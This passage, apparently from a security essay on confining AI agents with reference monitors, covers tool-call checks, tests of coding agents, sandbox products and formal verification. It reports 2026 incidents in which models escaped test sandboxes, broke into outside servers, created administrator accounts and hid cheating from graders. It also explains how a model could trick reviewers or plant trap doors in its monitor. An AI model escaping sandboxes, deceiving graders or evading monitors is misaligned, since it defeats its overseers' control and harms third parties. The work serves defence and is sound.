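Errico recommends using several layers, including one that checks the meaning of tool calls and one in the kernel that catches anything the first misses. His ratings of the placements are design judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound. It assumes that the organisation controls at least one of the agent's code, its network or its host machine. If a vendor runs the agent on its own computers, the customer controls none of these and depends on the vendor to pause each tool call while the customer checks it against policy.

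### The *Ring-0 by Default* study

Li and colleagues also provide the fullest evidence about where real agents have their checks. Their paper's title refers to Ring 0, a processor's most privileged level, normally reserved for the kernel, because whatever a coding agent's model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

The researchers searched coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. They found equivalents for 11. Another 26 existed in a weaker form that relied on the model obeying instructions or on a check that did not cover every route. Fourteen worked differently; for example, resuming a session restores its text but not its running programs. The remaining 65 were missing, including file permissions, disk quotas and signatures on installed extensions. Only four of the 11 equivalents were protections,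 and all four acted at the boundary between the agent and its host.

For 84 of the mechanisms, the verdict rests on the researchers' own analysis of product documentation and design. The verdicts also cover only protection inside the agent, so sandboxing the whole agent changes none of them. For example, an agent in a container with a strict memory limit still counts as having no memory limit. The figure of 65 therefore shows how little an agent resembles an operating system and doesn't measure the danger to its user.

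Li and colleagues also tested 25 of the mechanisms directly on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, three command-line agents for developers. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from "missing" to "weaker". Each run used a fresh container with no internet access and no person to answer questions. In some runs, the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the actions for all three agents. In others, a fixed program issued the tool calls instead, to test whether the harness blocks an action regardless of which actions the model would choose.

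Most tests with the real model had five runs. The researchers used the Wilson method to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals. When something happens in all *n* runs, the lower end of this interval is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²). For five runs this is 0.57, so a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57 percent.

The agents also have permission modes, and many of the results come from "bypass" mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that many coding agents now run without anyone reviewing their actions, so this setting isn't unusual.

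In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even when the fixed program disguised the path. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not. In the default mode and an intermediate mode called "edits", Codex CLI relied on a kernel-enforced sandbox and Claude Code on user approval. But in bypass mode, a shell command could write outside the folder under all three agents. When the real model ran Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Nobody had hijacked the model; it used the shell to finish its task.

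This mode removes checks by design, but Gemini CLI kept one, and an honest model got round it without any encouragement.

**Networks.** In a test by Li and colleagues, the web-page tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address belonged to an internal machine, but a shell command reached one under all three agents, including Codex CLI. With the real model in control, Codex CLI reached the machine in five of five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five. Claude Code never reached it, but only because the model never tried. Li and colleagues don't say which permission mode they used for this test.

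In bypass mode, all three agents could rewrite their own settings files in five of five runs each. Gemini CLI could also do this in all five runs in edits mode. The test did not show that the agents would adopt the new settings.

**Session records.** Agents keep a transcript of each session so that the user can resume it later. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, while a filter on shell syntax happened to stop Gemini CLI. The researchers then added a forged entry to each agent's transcript and resumed the session. When the entry was in the right format, all three agents passed it to the model as a user message, in eight of eight runs each. Whoever can write to the transcript can therefore give the model instructions that appear to come from the user. The forged message brings no extra permissions, because a resumed session does not inherit the earlier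 permission mode.

**Sub-agents.** An agent can start other agents to work on parts of a task. In all 45 runs, across all three products and all three modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so handing it a risky job did not reduce the authority the job ran with.

Claude Code, in its "auto" mode, and Codex CLI can have a second model, the reviewer, approve or refuse the agent's actions. The researchers simulated five kinds of failure in each reviewer, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. When the reviewers were working, Codex CLI's approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. Its one refusal included a message that the agent could try another tool.

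Li and colleagues did not try to trick a reviewer into approving something harmful, so their results do not show how often that would work. This is a concern because both reviewers read the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and Codex CLI's reviewer also reads the agent's justification. A hostile model could write both to persuade the reviewer. Codex CLI also stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change.

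### Older tools that intercepted system calls

Security researchers ran into similar problems when they first tried to confine ordinary programs from the outside. Janus, built at Berkeley in 1996, was designed for the programs that web browsers launched to open downloaded files. It intercepted their system calls and checked them against a policy. In 2003 Tal Garfinkel, who had worked on a successor to Janus, described how such tools went wrong. His lessons also apply to intercepting an AI agent's tool calls.

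Timing causes one kind of failure. The tool checks a file name and then lets the kernel open the file. In between, another part of the program can replace the file with a link to a different one, so the kernel opens a file the tool never checked. The office has the same problem if the monitor approves mail to a contact called "accounts" and the mail tool then looks up the name again after somebody has edited the entry. To avoid this, the monitor should pass on the exact address it checked.

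Interception tools also missed indirect routes. A program forbidden to open a connection might cause another program to open one for it, just as the mail script might hand its message to a mail program already running on the machine. Some tools kept their own record of the kernel's state, such as which files a program had open, and made wrong decisions when the record did not match the kernel's actual state. A monitor that predicts a shell command's effect from its text runs a similar risk, because the shell may interpret the command differently.

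Even when a refusal is correct, the program may respond in a way that nobody planned, as Gemini CLI did when it switched from the file tool to the shell. Li and colleagues argue that agent hooks, which run a developer's code before each tool call, inherit the timing flaws of the older tools. They base this on the similarity of the designs and did not attempt such an attack on a hook in their experiments.

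### Where products of 2026 put the check

AWS's AgentCore service puts its check in a gateway. AWS states that enforcement applies to all tool traffic routed through the gateway, so a script that connects directly to the mail server bypasses the check unless something else blocks the connection. The gateway's policies are written in Cedar, a language in which each decision depends only on the current request.

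AWS released an extension of Cedar called Dogwood in summer 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood's rules can also refer to what the agent has already done. A rule can require an earlier approval, limit the number of calls in a period or cap a running total. The office could use it to forbid the assistant to mail suppliers once it has read the salary file.

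Such rules bring back the timing problem. In AWS's example, a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. Adding up requested transfers instead would stop the third.

The history also has to be reliable. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's documentation warns that users must authenticate events and use trustworthy timestamps. The agent would be a bad source for either. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, though they ignored a false date in a note in all 30. AWS also cautions that the interpreter it published is for experiments, not for controlling real systems.

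Strands Box, which AWS released as a preview for Mac computers, is meant to close the script route. Zorz quotes Marc Brooker of AWS as saying that the sandbox is there to ensure that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box." The macOS kernel confines the agent, which can act outside the sandbox only through four checkpoints that handle shell commands, Python code, calls to tool servers and network traffic. Each checkpoint gets a decision from a Dogwood engine, and all four record events in a single history.

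If the assistant calls a mail tool on a tool server, the checkpoint for tool servers handles the request. If it writes a Python script, the script must go through the Python and network checkpoints, and the rule about the salary file applies whichever program read the file. The network checkpoint can also hold the real keys for online services and add them to outgoing requests, so the script has access only to placeholders. With the three agents that Li and colleagues tested, by contrast, one program could read keys stored in the environment of another program belonging to the same user.

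Strands Box makes an exception for files that a user lets the agent access directly. The operating system enforces the limits on that access without consulting the policy engine. If the manager grants direct access to the whole documents folder, reading the salary file is not recorded in the history, and the rule about later mail never takes effect. The manager has to leave that file off the list of directly accessible files so that the agent can reach it only through the checkpoints. Brooker also admits that the interpreters and network code enlarge the trusted computing base, and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS has tested this code, but Zorz reports no trial against an agent that was trying to escape.

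Another AWS project, described in *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, avoids interception by running scripts in a language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can act only through operations that its runtime supplies, and the runtime checks each one against a Cedar policy. The assistant's script could not contact a mail server unless the developers had provided an operation for it. But existing scripts in other languages need rewriting.

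OpenShell, which began at NVIDIA and is now a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, applies its policy to a sandbox and its network connections. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that its developers are adopting Cedar partly because software can always compare two Cedar policies, for instance to check whether a revised policy permits anything the old one refused. Dogwood gives up this kind of analysis for any set of policies that includes rules about history, and OpenShell's developers hope to add such rules too.

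### Text on the screen and the link to the model

Even if a monitor checks every tool call, system call and connection, the assistant still has to show text to the manager. The monitor can control whether the assistant writes to the screen, but it does not assess what the text will lead a person to do. If a hijacked or hostile model falsely writes that a supplier has changed its bank account, the manager may send money to a thief. The assistant has made no forbidden request, and the manager is authorized to make the payment.

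Displayed text can also cause a connection by itself. Li and colleagues list image links among the ways data can leave an agent. When a chat window loads an image, it contacts an address that the model wrote, and that address could contain the salaries. This is ordinary network access, so a monitor can cover it if its designers remember that the chat window makes connections too.

The connection to the model's provider is harder to deal with. Many agents use a model that runs on another company's computers, so the harness has to send that company everything the model reads. AWS Labs counts model services among the destinations that an agent needs to reach from its sandbox. When the assistant opens the salary file, the salaries go to the provider even if the assistant never tries to send mail. The monitor can stop the assistant from reading the file, but it cannot let the model read the file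 without the provider receiving the contents. A company that does not want its provider to have the salaries must either run the model on its own machines or keep the file away from the assistant.

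## Can the monitor be kept out of the model's reach?

Checking every action is little use if the model can switch off the checks. The 1972 panel therefore required a monitor to be tamper-proof, and Anderson meant this to rule out changes made by hand as well as by a program. The panel assumed that the attacker was a skilled programmer with an account on the machine, who would look for a mistake in the operating system that gave them supervisory control, the unlimited privilege with which the system itself ran. They could then use the system's own routines to fetch secret files, replace parts of the system with altered ones, or open the file that listed the authorised users and often their passwords.

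What such a person could do depended on how freely they could program the machine. A user who could write in assembly language, or in most higher-level languages, had nearly every tool an attack required. A user restricted to a fixed set of transactions had fewer, but could still send unexpected commands or nonsensical values and see what broke. Anderson thought such restrictions reduced the threat without removing it. The office assistant was in the restricted user's position, able only to send odd requests to the mail and file tools, until the manager let it run commands. It could then write programs to attack the computer it runs on.

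### An attacker that runs in thousands of copies

A malicious program in 1972 did only what its author had thought of. If the attack failed, the author had to work out why and write another. A capable agent can do that work itself, and its operators may run it thousands of times. If each run has probability *p* of finding a way past the monitor, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

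1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in 10,000, a single run is very unlikely to succeed, but 10,000 runs have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. AI companies easily run that many. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Agents that can leave each other messages will do better than the formula predicts, because when one finds a flaw, the others can use it.

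### What the monitor stands on

An agent monitor is a program, so it relies on the machine underneath it and the people who run it. The table applies this to the office assistant. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines, and a network proxy is a server that passes the agent's traffic to the outside.

| Layer | What the monitor needs from it | What a model could do through a flaw in it |
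|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Separate memory for the agent and the monitor | Change the monitor while it runs |
| Hypervisor or kernel | A sandbox the agent cannot leave | Act from outside the sandbox, where nothing checks it |
| Network proxy | Traffic only to approved destinations | Contact any machine that the proxy can contact |
| Rule files | The correct policy and contact list | Add the stranger to the contact list |
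| Logs | A true history of the agent's actions | Erase the record of reading the salary file |
| Operators' credentials | Proof that an administrator made a change | Change the rules in the administrator's name |

A flaw in any one of these layers can defeat a monitor whose own code is perfect. This includes the logs, because some rules depend on what the assistant has already done. If a rule forbids sending mail once the assistant has read the salary file, the monitor must check the log to enforce it, and an assistant that can alter the log can evade the rule. Some coding agents can edit their own rule files and records.

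Designers can add further barriers, such as a proxy on a separate machine that blocks mail to strangers even if the monitor fails. If two barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, both will fail together only one time in 10,000. But if the same administrator's password opens both, anyone who obtains it can get past both.

### The package server at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and ran them without the safeguards used in its products. The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server running Artifactory, another company's product, which fetched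 packages from public collections and kept copies.

This server was meant to supply software, but it took requests from the models and stood between them and the internet. By Wagner's test, it was therefore part of the TCB responsible for keeping them off the internet. Anderson warned in 1972 that connected computers accept each other's messages on the doubtful assumption that the sender is secure, and that an attacker who controls one machine may compromise the whole network.

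According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server in May, using a credential OpenAI had given them all. By the end of the month, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. In late June, agents under test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and withdrew the shared credential from new work.

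Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began to exploit a different flaw in the same product. The next day, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of these agents from connecting to the internet, so it bypassed the controls through the package server. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and copied four private code repositories.

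OpenAI had meant this boundary to be secure, and the models got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The shared credential and the decision to let the test continue made matters worse, but neither was the flaw that let the agents out. The events also fit Anderson's complaint that patching an insecure system obscures the ways in without doing much about the underlying problem. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from the environment, and so from the TCB.

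Models sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automated grader by altering their outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used.

The models were trying to find the answers to their test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected calling the agent rogue and said that it had cheated at a task somebody gave it. No outsider had hijacked the models, although OpenAI found that messages from some agents drew others away from their tasks, much as an injected instruction would.

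These models had therefore not been hijacked, and the evidence suggests they were not hostile either. But a hostile model would need the same skills to escape, and it would have more reason to hide what it was doing. OpenAI's models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader.

### Anthropic's open connection

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises had left the connection open. The models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

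The boundary here was misconfigured, so the models had nothing to tamper with. In the panel's terms, complete mediation failed. The incidents are good evidence that skilled organisations can wrongly believe they have a boundary, but weak evidence of how hard a sound sandbox is to break. Testing every route to the internet before the exercises began would have exposed the misconfiguration.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic partly withdrew this account. It concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer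 signs that the environment was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to conceal what they did.

The investigators also tested various monitors on the records. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no harm was being done. Persuasion can therefore produce a wrong verdict without any tampering with the monitor, its rules or its records. A contact-list check isn't vulnerable to this, because no argument in the message changes whether an address is on the list.

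Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that their tests lacked the safeguards in their products. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. This reduces how often models attempt an escape, but it does not make the sandbox stronger against a model that ignores the prompt.

### Exercises misconfigured on purpose

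After these incidents, Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of them, with the weaknesses deliberately left in. One is a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the systems the model may attack. In this test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Other tasks are impossible without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary, and Mythos 5 was again the most willing to leave the sandbox. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

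Every model faced the same gap in the misconfigured exercise, so the fall from 80 to 30 percent reflects a change in what the models tend to do. It doesn't show how well a strong sandbox would contain any of them. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, they always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A hostile model that recognised a test would behave well in it, so a low rate is more reassuring about careless models than about hostile ones.

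A sandbox can also have an unintended flaw. Anthropic reports that, during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

A sandbox that holds against one model may not hold against a more capable one. In an evaluation published in November 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The evaluation concerned AI research, so it does not show how much better Mythos 5.2 would be at escaping a sandbox. But the panel wanted a monitor that would hold however skilled the attacker was, and a sandbox that holds only because the model inside lacks the skill to escape does not meet that requirement.

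### Flaws that the builders plant

The panel also feared that a system's own developers might install trap doors. Anderson described an application that behaves normally until a confederate types a particular string of characters, which would take no skill. The Air Force could have only cleared programmers write its applications, but outside manufacturers wrote and regularly updated the operating system underneath, which might still contain a trap door.

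Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that even reading all of the source code might not reveal a trap door. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for the machine. The compiler is also a program, so an earlier compiler has to translate it.

Thompson first imagined altering the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the Unix login program. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the alteration. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker translates this version once, installs it and restores the original source code. Every compiler later built with the installed one carries both alterations, although the source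 code contains no trace of either. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, which Karger and Schell revisited in 2002.

Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." David A. Wheeler softened this in 2005 by proposing a way to check a suspect compiler. The user compiles its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the suspect compiler really came from that source, the two should match. The second compiler does not have to be trustworthy, as long as it does not contain the same trap door.

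An AI company that uses its own models as programmers is in the same position as the Air Force. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before their release, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a company's models also write its monitors, a hostile model may have helped build the mechanism meant to confine it. It could leave a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and a later copy of the same model could look for it. The two copies might not need to communicate, since the later one may well look where it would have hidden the flaw itself. If the model also reviews the code, it can let the flaw through every time, much as Thompson's compiler reproduced its own alterations.

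An attacker could also hijack a model into planting a flaw by putting instructions in a document the model reads while programming. The instructions would remain as evidence, and an honest reviewer, human or machine, would have no reason to overlook the flaw.

Models took two related actions in the 2026 incidents, though neither put a trap door in a monitor. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves on the package server, and staff removed 22 of them during the cleanup on 20 July. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, from which the model obtained credentials. Both models were trying to complete tests, but an organisation that builds its monitor from public packages has reason to worry about the second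 case. A machine-checked proof could remove the need to trust the monitor's author, if people can state exactly what the monitor must do.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and repair them. It has some evidence for this, since its models found further flaws in the package server's software while reviewing the July incident. OpenAI reported those flaws to the manufacturer. Hugging Face's staff used open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Anthropic is also giving more security teams access to its strongest models (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

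Defenders have several advantages. They can read the monitor's source code, search it for flaws before connecting any agent, and take it offline for repair. They can also keep checking the configuration. OpenAI now recommends that organisations have AI agents constantly try to break their most important security guarantees, because a harmless-looking change can undo a guarantee that held last week. In Anthropic's exercises, an agent doing this would only have had to open a web page to break the guarantee.

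But the defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. OpenAI repaired its package server in the first week of July and lost control of it again within days. Flaws are easier to find in a smaller system, so the reply works better for a monitor of a few thousand lines than for a commercial server product on top of a full operating system. Anderson's objection to the tiger teams applies even to a small monitor, since a failed attack doesn't rule out a route that nobody has tried.

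The defenders' plan is reasonable when the concern is a hijacked model, because the models that search for flaws are honest and the attacker is someone else. But if a company asks a model that may itself be hostile to search its own monitor, the model could report some flaws and keep others to exploit. A company can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, for the same reason that Wheeler used a second compiler, although models trained on similar data might miss the same flaws. Engineers can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, whichever model found it, but they have no comparable way to confirm a model's report that no flaws remain.

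## Can the monitor be small enough to prove correct?

A machine-checked proof can rule out flaws of a definite kind, which a search that finds no flaws cannot do. The 1972 panel wanted a monitor small enough for such a proof. Proofs of real software were rare for decades because they took so much work, but AI has now sharply reduced that work. Engineers can already prove the decision-making part of an agent monitor correct, but that part still runs on much larger software that nobody has proved correct.

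### What a proof covers

A proof needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For the part of the office monitor that checks addresses, a single line might be enough:

for every contact list *C* and every address *a*, if the check allows *a*, then *a* ∈ *C*.

A tester can try a million addresses, but a proof covers all possible addresses and lists because it is about the program's instructions, not particular inputs. The proof depends on assumptions, such as how the processor carries out each instruction. If an assumption is false, the program may violate its specification even though the proof contains no mistake.

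The standard example is seL4, whose developers completed their first proof in 2009. It is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that keeps only a few basic services, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. File systems and most device software run outside it as ordinary programs. Even so, proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At the same rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years.

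The 2009 proof showed that the C code does only what a formal specification of the kernel allows. This rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission, and that on some processors the compiled instructions match the C code. With that match proved, the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct, so an altered compiler like Thompson's could not add a trap door without breaking the proof.

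The proofs still assume that the hardware works as described and that a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the code that manages the processor's caches are correct. They do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of programs, and *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) notes that they offer no defence against physical attacks on the hardware.

An engineer could run an agent and its monitor as separate programs on seL4. The seL4 proofs would then be strong grounds for believing that the agent cannot alter the monitor, provided that whoever set up the system did not give it permission to. Showing that the monitor looks up addresses correctly would take a separate proof, because the seL4 proofs do not cover the programs that run on it.

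Few agent monitors have a proof of correctness. Zhang's own system, PunkGo, keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do, and the paper sketches proofs of five properties, including that no agent can act outside its declared limits. These sketches cover the design. Zhang assumes the code follows it and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. The Orange Book's A1 class left the same gap between design and code.

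### The price of a proof in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the years of expert effort such work used to require. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of seL4's.

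The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a specification that the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The proofs cover every input up to a certain size, while the tests covered only a sample.

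EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and only inputs under 64 megabytes. They treat each program as a single-threaded binary for RISC-V, an open processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real system. Claude patched some bugs along the way and could not prove some other targets. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

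The comparison with seL4 is inexact because seL4's specification describes everything the kernel is supposed to do, while these specifications require only that a program finish without certain errors. An address check that approved every unknown address could therefore still meet its specification. The entry points also exercise only part of each library, so the libraries may have other bugs.

Proofs of this limited kind would still be useful for a monitor. An agent writes the text of every tool call, and the monitor must parse that text before it can look anything up. If a malformed tool call could make the monitor overwrite its own memory, a hijacked or hostile model might take control of the monitor. A proof that no input causes a memory error would rule out this attack.

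Other projects are reducing the assumptions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program compiled for x86, the type of processor in most servers. x86 is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V but far more widely used. Leip points out that a proof about the compiled program, unlike one about its source code, does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

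*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a framework for verifying xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT, with the help of AI agents. Its model of the machine includes interrupts, power failures, the tables that control access to memory, and devices that write to memory directly. Because of such devices, KSOS's designers had to put device software inside the kernel.

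### Checking a proof that nobody reads

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof assistant, and nobody will read them or needs to, because a short program checks them. In proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, the author writes an argument in small formal steps, and the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The checker is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, and the checker rejects any proof that contains an invalid step.

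In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann concludes that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Models can also write very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof in which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and established 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Mathematicians had needed months to verify the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's original proof.

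The arrangement is structured like a reference monitor, with a small trusted program checking the output of a large untrusted one. It also helps when a hostile model writes the monitor meant to confine it. The model can write both the code and the proof, but if it hides a trap door that lets mail through to strangers, the code no longer meets the specification, so no valid proof exists. The same holds for an honest model that somebody has hijacked.

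A reviewer still has to check the axioms a proof relies on and the software underneath it. Lean lets an author add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, so a dishonest author could assume the conclusion. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Errors in the software underneath are harder to catch. The programming blog kirancodes.me describes how ten AI agents built a version of the zlib compression library in Lean and proved it correct. The proof did not cover the Lean runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run, and the blog reports a buffer overflow there, which is a kind of memory error.

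The specification needs the most attention, because no program can check whether it expresses what people meant. The one-line specification for the address check looks reasonable, but a check that refuses everybody satisfies it, and so does a correct check that the harness never calls. A dishonest author could add a harmless-looking condition, such as "if the contact list is in alphabetical order". The theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee nothing if the office's list were in some other order.

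People therefore have to read and understand the specification, including its conditions. A one-line specification is easy to read, but seL4's runs to thousands of lines and requires specialists. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. It discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 restate the code of a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The paper considers this an excellent way to find bugs, but the method does not establish that the toolkit is correct, since the proofs are about the model's restatement of the code. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

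### Tether: run the command first, then decide

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, treated the model as untrusted and did not distinguish between a hijacked agent and one that is itself hostile.

A monitor that reads a command before it runs can only predict the command's effects. Tether instead runs the command immediately in a disposable copy of the file system. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into a temporary layer. A proxy holds any request the command makes to another machine.

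Meanwhile, a component called Isolate records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading a file, copying a file or uploading one to a network address. A policy engine written in Lean then compares the actions with the rules. If the engine allows them, Tether applies the temporary changes to the real files and releases the network request. Otherwise it throws the changes away and drops the request. Like other checks on system calls, this works the same way whether the agent uses a command or a script.

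The policy engine also keeps labels. Each file *f* has a label σ(*f*), which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. A second label, *T*, records the most restricted material that the agent has read so far. Writing ⊔ for the higher of two labels, the main updates are, slightly simplified:

- when the agent reads *f*, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*);
- when a command copies *f* to *g*, σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*);
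- when the agent writes its own text to *g*, σ(*g*) becomes σ(*g*) ⊔ *T*.

Copying a file does not change *T* because its contents never reach the model. A parallel pair of labels, Trusted and Untrusted, records whether data came from a reliable source.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with three commands. A company's server inventory is labeled Sensitive, a status report is labeled Public, and a rule lets an agent upload a file to GitHub, an outside website, only if the file is labeled Public.

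The agent begins by uploading the report. The upload program opens the file, reads it, makes a connection and sends the data, and Isolate translates these system calls into an upload of the report. The report is labeled Public, so the policy engine allows the upload. Next, the agent copies the inventory over the report. No rule forbids this, so Tether carries it out, and the report's label changes to Sensitive. Then the agent repeats its original upload command. Isolate infers the same action, but the policy engine refuses it because the report is now Sensitive.

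A Cedar policy judges each request on its own, so it would have to treat the two uploads alike. Dogwood, which adds rules about history, can catch the trick by looking for an earlier copy of the inventory. But it keeps no labels on files, so its rules have to spell out each possible chain of copies. If there are *m* kinds of action that copy data, covering chains of up to *k* steps takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

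patterns. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four steps, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five steps evades them all. A cruder Dogwood rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a new report copied from a public template. In Tether, the label travels with each copy, so one rule covers chains of any length.

### What Lean proves about Tether

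The researchers wrote a policy of 24 rules and used Lean to prove seven invariants, which are statements that stay true after every step the policy allows.

| Invariant | What the policy guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | An agent that starts without Secret data never reads any |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges |
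| System integrity | No action changes a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After seeing such data, an agent loses most of those exceptions too |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local machines, and Sensitive data reaches only those and listed services |
| Host blocklist | Nothing goes to a blocked machine |
| Host allowlist | If there is a list of approved machines, the agent contacts no others except local ones and listed services |

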